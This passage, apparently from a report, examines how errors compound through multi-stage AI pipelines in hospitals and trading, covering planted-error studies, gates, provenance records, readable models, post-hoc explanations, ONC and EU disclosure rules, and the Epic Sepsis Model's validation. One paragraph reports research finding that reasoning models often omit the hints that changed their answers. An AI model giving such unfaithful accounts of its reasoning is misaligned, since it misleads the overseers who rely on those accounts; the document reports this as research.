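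In hospitals, loops can form through the records that models learn from. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) summarises a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The simulation covered three scenarios, in which a hospital retrains a model it has been using, builds a new model after using another, or runs two at once. It showed that using a model can change the patterns it was trained on, which makes models perform worse. For example, if an alert leads to early treatment and the patients recover, a model retrained on their records may learn that the warning signs were harmless. In trading, a loop can form when an algorithm's orders move the price it reads, or when several firms' algorithms react to one another.

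### Errors that coincide, cancel or get repaired

Different stages often make errors on the same cases. A patient with a rare blood condition, for example, might cause errors in the analyser, the risk model and the dosing rule. If all five stages in the worked example erred on the same 5% of cases, 95% of runs would be error-free, compared with 75% if no two stages ever erred on the same case. The independence formula gives 77%, near the bottom of that range, so it is already a pessimistic estimate when error rates are low.

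The range is wider for unreliable steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if they always succeed together, and zero if one always fails when the other succeeds. Testing each step alone would give the same results in both cases.

Multiplying the stages' success rates is exact if each rate is the chance that a stage works when all the earlier stages have worked. The estimate is too optimistic if a team measured a stage on cleaner or easier data than it receives in the pipeline. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), on software that works out value-added tax, points out that handoffs between stages can also introduce failures. Brigham's amiodarone fault was a handoff failure. The drug dictionary and the alert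 rule each worked as their makers intended, so testing either one separately would have found nothing wrong. Testing each stage on the actual output of the stage before it gives a better estimate.

Errors can also cancel out. If a scale reads 10% high and a later rule sets doses about 10% too low, the patient gets roughly the right dose, although the formula counts two errors. If an engineer then corrects only the scale, the patient gets too low a dose.

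Later stages may also repair errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails with probability b, so the share of errors that are repaired is r ÷ (r + b). If b is 5%, a system with a 15% chance of repair at each step recovers from three errors in four, and one with a 1% chance recovers from one in six. Hidden errors, like the silent alert failures at Brigham, have a low r. The paper also cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents rarely caught their own mistakes.

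Correcting errors at each step can keep a very long chain free of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in more than a million steps. MAKER had several model runs vote on each move. Without correction, a chain of that length with one error per 100,000 steps would finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. MAKER's per-step error rate stayed stable as the puzzle grew. But the researchers could measure and tune that rate before the long run because every step of the puzzle has a known correct move, which is rarely true of a diagnosis or a trading decision.

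### Planted errors in a chain of language models

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed planted errors through a pipeline of four language-model agents that analysed companies' accounts. The first agent extracted figures from official filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned them into prose, and the fourth checked the text for consistency without seeing the filings. The researchers used 140 questions with known numerical answers and planted 346 wrong figures right after extraction, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

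The errors became harder to find as they changed form. A wrong cost figure turned into a wrong growth rate, and then into a sentence about pressure on the company's costs. GPT-4o, judging plausibility without the source documents, flagged 72% of the errors after the first stage and 51% after the last. For a simple program that compared numbers with the correct values, the rate fell from 92% to 67%. Some of this decline may come from errors that dropped out of the text, because the study did not separate those from errors that remained but went undetected.

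A stronger model helped only up to a point. The best of the five models that Singh and Pawar tested caught 87% of errors after the first stage. Shifted percentages often looked absurd, but a wrong dollar amount could be normal for the company's size, so even a strong model would need to check the filing to catch it.

The researchers then compared three versions of the pipeline. Without gates, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report. A number-matching gate at the end reduced this to 58.4%, while using the same gate after each of the first three agents reduced it to 16.2%. The gate after extraction caught 75.4% of the errors, the second gate 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar therefore advise building the gate after extraction first, and consider the third hard to justify on a limited budget.

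They explain the pattern with a Markov model, in which the next state of an error depends only on its current one. An error moves from a raw fact to a derived figure, then to narrative, and finally becomes invisible. Its chance of survival is the product of its chances of escaping each gate:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured 16.2% is fairly close, but two larger departures partly offset each other. The gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, whereas independent gates would have caught about 89%. The gate after extraction caught 261 of the 346 errors, and the other two caught only five more. All three ran the same program against the same kind of reference values, so a figure in a format that one gate could not match usually got past the others too. In the other direction, about 39% of errors never reached the final report even in the pipeline without gates.

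The study's figures also understate how well late checks worked. Earlier corrections had left only 24.6% of the planted errors in the text by the time the final check ran, so catching 10.7% of the original total meant catching more than four in ten of those that remained. The final check could flag errors but could not correct them or hold back the report, so it had almost no way to lower the survival rate. A hospital or bank could allow its final check to do either.

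The advice to check early is still sound, because a program can check a raw number against its source more easily than a sentence built on that number. The correction must also reach the next stage. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it. Singh and Pawar did not test shifts below 5%, which their gates would probably have caught less often. They also warn that the rates may differ in medical summaries, where facts are less clear-cut.

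### Predicting a system from its parts

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether measurements of single agents can predict how a whole system responds to an error. They ran the same question with and without a planted error and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. They then used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on.

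The method, REPA, multiplies the estimates along each route through the system, then adds the results. If one agent passes on 60% of a change and the next passes on half of that, 30% arrives at the end. A second route that carries 20% would bring the total to 50%. REPA uses a small table of factors for each agent rather than a single number, because one kind of error can turn into another. For instance, a factual mistake might lead the next agent to give an irrelevant answer.

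The researchers tested REPA on three base models and six ways of connecting the agents. They compared the predicted and actual order of the systems' responses with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. REPA scored 0.83 to 0.85, while a single multiplier for the whole system scored 0.04 to 0.27. REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the responses, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 to 0.29 for the single multiplier. It can help a team judge which design is more fragile, but it cannot forecast how many answers will be wrong.

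In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when all agents received the same false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. The agents could often outvote or correct one misled agent, but they had no defence against an error in their common source. This simpler result matters more for pipeline design, because it implies that a patient record or price feed that every stage reads should be checked more thoroughly than an input that only one stage uses.

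Language models can give different answers to the same question, so studies of this kind have to separate the effects of planted errors from chance. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the stored memory of agents, and 267 answers turned wrong. Of these, 209 became right again when the researchers restored the one altered fact. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred in a control run. Without these checks, the study would have wrongly attributed about a fifth of the failures to the planted errors. Yu and colleagues set their models to minimise random variation in the runs on which they based their predictions.

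The results come from general-knowledge questions on topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Across ten question sets, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Another language model scored the errors, and its scores matched the reference scores better for factual errors than for invented content. A hospital using the method would have to repeat the measurements on its own agents, with about 100 paired runs for each.

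### A simulated loop in primary care

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) examines five tools that a general practice might use for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. Regulators and buyers assess each tool separately, so they usually treat such tools as lower-risk than clinical software. The study ran 100 simulations of 1,000 artificial patients and calculated the ratio of the pipeline's total error to the sum of the tools' separate errors. A ratio of 1 means that the errors simply add up.

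| Simulated pipeline | Ratio | Interval reported |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |
| All five tools, no feedback | 1.01 | 0.93–1.10 |
| All five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.25 | 2.03–2.49 |

The errors partly cancelled with two tools, but with five in a row they roughly added up, as the simple chain formula predicts for small errors. The loop more than doubled the total, which corresponds to a g of about 0.55. About 61% of the simulated harm concerned patients' care, mainly because patients missed interventions.

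These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, which included a 2% inflation in the recorded amount of doctors' work, an 8-point shift towards higher-paid visit codes, and a 28% error rate in triage. The values come from separate published studies of different tools, and no practice supplied data on all five working together. The intervals reflect random variation between runs, not uncertainty about the assumptions. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in April 2026.

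The study concludes that regulators should "govern the loop, not the tool". The simulation is a reason to look for loops when several low-risk tools share data, but a practice would have to measure its own loops before concluding that they matter more than a triage tool that is wrong 28% of the time.

### Moving calculation into fixed code

Another way to reduce compounding is to replace an unreliable stage with ordinary program code, which performs the same calculation every time, whereas a language model's answer may vary slightly or be wrong. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about fixed deposits, which are savings accounts that pay a set rate for a set period. Language-model agents classify the customer's question, extract details such as the amount and dates, and plan the calculation. Python code then looks up the interest rate and does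 the arithmetic, and a language model writes the reply.

The researchers tested it on 126 questions, of which 101 required calculation. An answer counted as correct only if it was within one rupee of the true amount. They gave the comparison models the same formulas and rate tables in a single prompt.

| System | Calculation questions | Policy questions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFQA with a 17-billion-parameter model | 96% | 72% |
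| CIFQA with a 70-billion-parameter model | 90% | not reported |
| CIFQA with an 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45% | 88% |

Fixed code helped with arithmetic, but accuracy fell to 69% when the smallest model used the same code, below two of the models that did their own calculations. If a model extracts the wrong date, the code calculates correctly from the wrong input. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that extraction and routing errors can pass into later stages. Their claim that design matters more than model size therefore holds only for models that are good enough at reading the question.

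The code also has to contain the right rules. When the researchers switched off the part that adjusts interest for leap years and periods that cross a year boundary, the system answered only 12 of the 25 affected questions correctly. A person or a language model might make that mistake occasionally, but code makes it every time the rule applies. Because its errors are perfectly correlated, they are easier to reproduce and fix, but one bad rule affects every customer in the same position.

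The evaluation covers only one product, and newer models have since replaced the ones it compared. The researchers tuned CIFQA on 21 questions and state that they tested it on the rest, but the published results add up to all 126, so it is unclear whether they kept the tuning questions out of the test.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) reports similar results for language models that translate questions about software into a specialised query language. In one design, the model wrote the query itself. In another, it filled in a fixed form and ordinary code built the query. The form raised the share of correct results by 15 to 25 percentage points for large models but only 3 to 5 points for small ones, which often failed to fill it in properly. An agent that chose its own tools step by step did worst and used about eight times as much text. Even the best combination was right only 58% of the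 time.

The same separation could suit medical scores and drug doses, where the formula is public and the hard part is finding the right values in the chart. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) evaluates language models on such calculations by marking the choice of formula, the extraction of values and the arithmetic separately. Its automated marking agreed with experts more closely than pairs of human annotators agreed with each other, except on extraction. If a hospital hands the arithmetic to code, extraction becomes the main source of error, and it is also the hardest stage to check automatically.

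### Whether to multiply error rates

The most direct test of multiplying success rates comes from office software. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on chains of up to 20 tasks, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. The researchers work for Postman, which makes tools for connecting software. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks predicted that models would complete 41.4% of the 20-task chains, but they completed 74.4%.

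Part of that gap comes from the grading. Later tasks depended on only some of the earlier ones, and the grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Models could therefore pass a 20-task chain without completing every task, and efficient runs took a median of 14 actions. The researchers also excluded chains that no model had passed, and including them lowers the success rate to 61%. Still, in 77% of the failed runs, the model did the work correctly and went wrong only when it delivered the final answer, which does not look like a steady build-up of errors.

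Some healthcare researchers use multiplication to set safety limits. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that a chain of three language-model judges, each 85% accurate, has a 39% chance of at least one error, which exceeds the proposed limit for one of its risk tiers. The review estimates the judges' error rates from how often they agree with reference answers, and it describes the limits as preliminary until someone tests them on real pipelines. The calculation is a reasonable quick way to reject a weak design or decide how accurate each stage needs to be, but the APIFlow result suggests that it will often overestimate how frequently a pipeline fails.

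Multiplication predicts too few clean cases when several stages fail on the same cases, but its error is more dangerous with gates. When several gates miss the same errors, more errors get through than it predicts. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, three gates that should have caught 89% of errors caught 77%. A vendor that multiplies the miss rates of three similar checks can arrive at a catch rate that the pipeline will never achieve. If two gates read the same record or run on the same model, it is safer to assume that the second adds nothing until a test with planted errors shows that it does.

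## Making an opaque system checkable

A gate can catch an error only if whoever runs it has something to compare the output with. Secrecy can hide whether a model has ever worked on patients like a hospital's own, and the remedy is disclosure. Complexity can hide the reason for an alert, a problem that readable models and added explanations are meant to address. When a system acts quickly, it can be hard to see which data and program version produced an action, so a record of both should be attached to each output.

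### What vendors have to disclose

The main US disclosure rule for hospital software came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that sets the criteria for certified record systems. ONC (2024) revised its criteria for CDS, which it calls "decision support interventions". From January 2025, developers had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they included in a certified record system. These attributes, which the California Department of Justice (2026) likens to a nutrition label, cover the tool's intended use, target patients and users, known risks, training data, inputs and external validation. Developers also had to let users view and change this information, and had to manage the tools' risks. If a tool had no external test, its developer could state that the information was unavailable, which would also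 be useful to a buyer.

Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A change to the certification criteria therefore affects almost every US hospital.

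ONC withdrew these requirements in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the source attributes, users' access to them, and the risk-management duties will be removed on 28 December. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14 after many objections, but it still removed the source attributes.

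ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" doing so. It also argued that the rule burdened developers of record systems but not other sellers of health AI. California objected, citing an inquiry it began in 2022. Many hospitals had told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances and that vendors treated important details as proprietary. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

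ONC is probably right about bedside use, because a nurse responding to a pager alert will not read 31 attributes. But a purchasing committee may read them once, before it signs a contract, and the software would have no record of it. The requirement had also applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it. California's evidence shows that hospitals want the information, but neither side offered evidence that it had changed a purchase or prevented an error.

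US hospitals will now have to obtain the same facts by contract. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that this shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital can copy the old list of attributes into its tender documents, though a small hospital with one realistic supplier may get fewer answers than a large one.

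The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Providers of "high-risk" AI, which includes many AI medical devices and software that triages emergency patients, must design the system so that its users can interpret the output, and supply instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The system must also log its operation automatically. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements and leaving their AI mainly to the device regulations.

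Trading algorithms are not on the Act's high-risk list. Under the MiFID II technical standards, a firm that buys trading software remains fully responsible for it and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet its obligations. The firm therefore has a reason to press its vendor for information, but this rule does not require the vendor to provide it.

Even complete disclosure describes a model only as it was when its maker tested it. For example, an accurate label on Brigham's amiodarone alert would have been the same before and after the drug's code changed.

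### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she disputes the belief that a readable model must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on well-organised data with meaningful variables, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments. A team can then choose the readable model with little loss of accuracy.

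One readable form is an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + f₃(asthma) + …

A doctor can inspect each curve to see how the model treats every age or heart rate. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a model of this type, with some terms for pairs of inputs, to records of patients with pneumonia. It ranked patients about as well as less readable methods. It also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. But a hospital using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have discharged people who needed that care.

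In a similar case from finance, the credit-scoring company FICO helped run a 2018 contest in which teams were to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried. Rudin's argument requires data with meaningful columns, such as lending data. Deep learning often has a real advantage on raw scans and streams of market quotes, which lack such columns. Her group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these are harder to design, and people still have to interpret the resemblance.

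People who can read a model may still miss its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a short, clear model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted participants. Laypeople pricing apartments are poor proxies for doctors or risk officers, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a readable model helps people catch errors. A readable model helps most when someone examines it without time pressure before installation, as Caruana's team did.

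### Explanations added afterwards

A team that keeps an opaque model can add a second method to explain each output. For images, this is usually a heat map, which colours the areas where a change would most affect the model's answer. For a risk score, it is often a set of feature weights that divide the score among the inputs. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 5% risk for the average patient and 22% for this one. A common method, SHAP, might attribute 9 percentage points of the difference to lactate, 5 to heart rate and 3 to age. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over the possible orders. Language models can write a rationale in ordinary sentences.

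Explanations added to an opaque model can be plausible without reflecting what drove its output. Part of Rudin's objection is that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. SHAP has a related weakness with correlated inputs, because it may have to evaluate combinations that no real patient has, such as severe shock with normal blood pressure.

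In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test for heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced completely different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, still outlined the object almost as before. Those maps had been tracing edges in the image, which is why a doctor would have found them convincing.

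Written rationales have the same problem. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the test shows why a fluent chain of reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

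The quality of explanations can also vary between groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* evaluated software that rates surgeons' skill from video. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the software's explanations for needle handling scored about 0.54 when surgeons operated on smaller prostates and 0.47 when they operated on larger ones. A hospital that checks only the average reliability of explanations would miss such a gap.

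### What clinicians do with explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. In an online survey, 457 US hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the breathing failure of patients described to them. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients over 80. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. For the biased model, the heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

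| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the benefit may have been modest or zero. Most of the loss remained even though the heat maps had a good chance to work, since they pointed to visibly wrong places. The cases were written descriptions, and clinicians who can examine a patient might do better.

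The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study that suggests the same for a model that was usually right. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map accompanied the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, and some of these measured trust or satisfaction. In one, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly, but the survey could not test whether the maps improved their decisions.

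Written explanations looked better in an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists each worked on 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with CT or MRI images. One group worked without help. The others saw answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

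| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 24 | – | – |
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the top choice, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those given the diagnosis alone, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. The difference is about one and a half cases out of 20, but the step-by-step group had been given one more correct diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6%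 with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison dropped the cases where the format could matter most, so it also leaves unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

The researchers think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time with the list and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a wrong diagnosis alone, the figure was 30.6%, so the reasoning offered no visible protection compared with giving no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, the step-by-step group agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. They seem to have judged the diagnosis and paid little attention to the reasoning.

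*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a narrative review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output over contrary evidence) and can increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if it lets clinicians check the output quickly, for instance by linking to the laboratory result it relies on. They may need longer to assess a paragraph of medical argument than to assess the patient.

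Before a hospital pays for an explanation feature, it can test whether the explanations expose errors, but the test has to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, so it could not show this. Shuffling the reasons is a useful addition to the test. In ten cases, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* kept the AI's suggested insulin dose but shuffled the reasons given for it, without telling the doctors. If doctors are as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are not using the reasons to check the dose.

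### Records that travel with each output

Provenance is the record of where a value came from and what has happened to it since, which the next stage can use immediately and investigators can use later. FHIR, a data standard for exchanging health records, has a dedicated format for provenance. It also marks a laboratory result as preliminary, final or corrected, and can record why a value is missing. If a sepsis model fills in a normal lactate value because the patient's record has none, it can pass the value on labelled as assumed. The alert rule can then prompt clinicians to order a blood test when the score depends on that value.

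A score calculated at 2 a.m. looks current even if its most important input is a lactate sample taken eight hours earlier. Each output should therefore carry the time stamps of its inputs as well as its own, so that a gate can reject data past a set age. A label marking data as artificial might also have prevented Knight Capital's 2011 loss from leftover test data.

Systems often discard information about confidence at the first threshold. If the threshold is 50%, risks of 51% and 97% both become "alert", and later stages treat them alike. Passing on the probability prevents this, provided it is calibrated. A language model's own statement of confidence is a poor substitute, since Liu and colleagues note that the stated confidence of such models is high whether or not they are correct. Stages that do exact calculations also need to pass on the confidence of their inputs. If a model gives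 a deposit date with 90% confidence, the interest that code calculates from that date is no more certain.

EU trading law makes some of these records compulsory. Under MiFID II, exchanges must require their members to mark algorithm-generated orders and to identify the algorithm and the person responsible. Standards that took effect in 2018 also required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that regulators could put orders from different firms in sequence. Knight, a US firm, had no such labels in 2012. If each child order had carried an identifier for the function that generated it, Knight's staff might have found Power Peg before they removed the good code from seven servers.

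An identifier should also include a version number, which is easy to add. Without one, an investigator may know which algorithm acted but not how it worked that day. The researchers at Brigham and in Oregon lacked a reliable version history for some alert rules.

The argument for such records comes mostly from failures like these, not from trials that counted the errors the records prevented. The records also contain any mistakes made by the stage that writes them. For example, a lactate result filed under the wrong patient would still have a valid time stamp and the correct unit.

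### Whether a tested system needs an explanation

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not require explanations from a system that has performed well in rigorous tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain, because there is evidence that both drugs work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They consider explanations such as heat maps and feature weights useful to developers looking for faults but a poor way to justify a decision about one patient, so they call for thorough validation.

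Breast screening supplies good evidence for this view. The largest trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is MASAI, which randomised more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. These results hold whether or not anyone can explain a particular score. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so Sánchez treats the effect on both as unknown.

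The comparison with drugs is weaker for a model that is one stage in a pipeline, because its behaviour depends on codes, scanners and treatment habits that other people change, whereas a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. A trial tests one version of the model under the conditions of its time, so a team that relies on the trial has to notice when the model or the conditions have changed.

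Even a careful test on past records would miss some errors. Caruana's pneumonia model correctly learned that patients with asthma died less often, so recorded deaths would have confirmed the rule, including at any other hospital that sent such patients to intensive care. A trial that used the predictions to decide who went home could have exposed the danger, but only by harming patients, and perhaps too few for the harm to show in the average result. Trading strategies that sell protection against market crashes pose a similar problem. They can earn steady profits for years, so their records look excellent until a crash. A risk officer who can read a strategy's rules can see from the first day that it sells this protection.

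Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not reveal some other errors. If the record holds another patient's high lactate result, the explanation will correctly attribute the model's sepsis alert to high lactate, which makes the alert more persuasive even though the result belongs to someone else. Any programmer could read Brigham's amiodarone rule, but only someone who knew that the pharmacy had changed a code could see the fault. If an alert never fires, there is no output to explain. Readers also cannot easily judge whether a model gives a sensible factor slightly too much weight, but a test on a few thousand patients would measure that error.

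How much weight to put on each approach depends on how quickly and fairly outcomes reveal mistakes. An execution algorithm makes thousands of trades a day, and a firm can compare their cost with market prices, so it can rely mainly on testing to catch ordinary errors in price and timing. The approving committee has a strong reason to insist on a model it can read when treatment hides the outcome, as it did for patients with asthma, or when the worst loss comes once in a decade. The committee can also repair a readable model by hand. Caruana's team could remove the asthma term without changing the rest of the model, an edit with no simple equivalent in a deep network.

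## Testing a model where it will be used

A committee that decides to rely on testing needs results from where the model will run. A vendor's figures come from other hospitals' patients, codes and habits, and a trading strategy's past results come from a market where it was not yet trading. Teams usually test in three steps, each closer to real use. In retrospective validation, they run the model on the organisation's own past records and compare its outputs with what happened. In silent running, the model processes live data while the team records its outputs without showing them to anyone. In a limited release, a few wards act on the outputs, or a firm trades on them with a small amount of money.

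Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that only about 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had taken the first step of checking their accuracy on local data. Hundreds of hospitals also installed the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had tested it properly.

### The first version on one hospital's records

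Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient record systems, released the model in 2018. It recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552, or about 7%, involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. An accompanying editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), reports that with alerts triggered at a score of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%.

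The PPV follows from the other figures. At a sepsis rate of 7%, 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involve sepsis and 930 do not. The model catches 33% of the 70, or about 23, and wrongly flags 17% of the 930, or about 158:

PPV = 23 ÷ (23 + 158) ≈ 13%

The one-point difference from the published figure comes from rounding the sepsis rate, which was exactly 6.6%. The raw counts give the same answer. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so 843 of its flags, or 12.1%, were correct. Only 183 of those 843 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. A clinician would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

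Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Comparing two AUROCs can easily mislead a buyer if they are based on different definitions.

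Poor results were not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65 from three studies of the model, covering about 923,000 cases. Results varied widely between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital comparison in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients often have abnormal readings for reasons other than sepsis, so a hospital that treats many of them cannot assume the model will perform as well there as it does on average.

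### How a model learns from clinicians' suspicion

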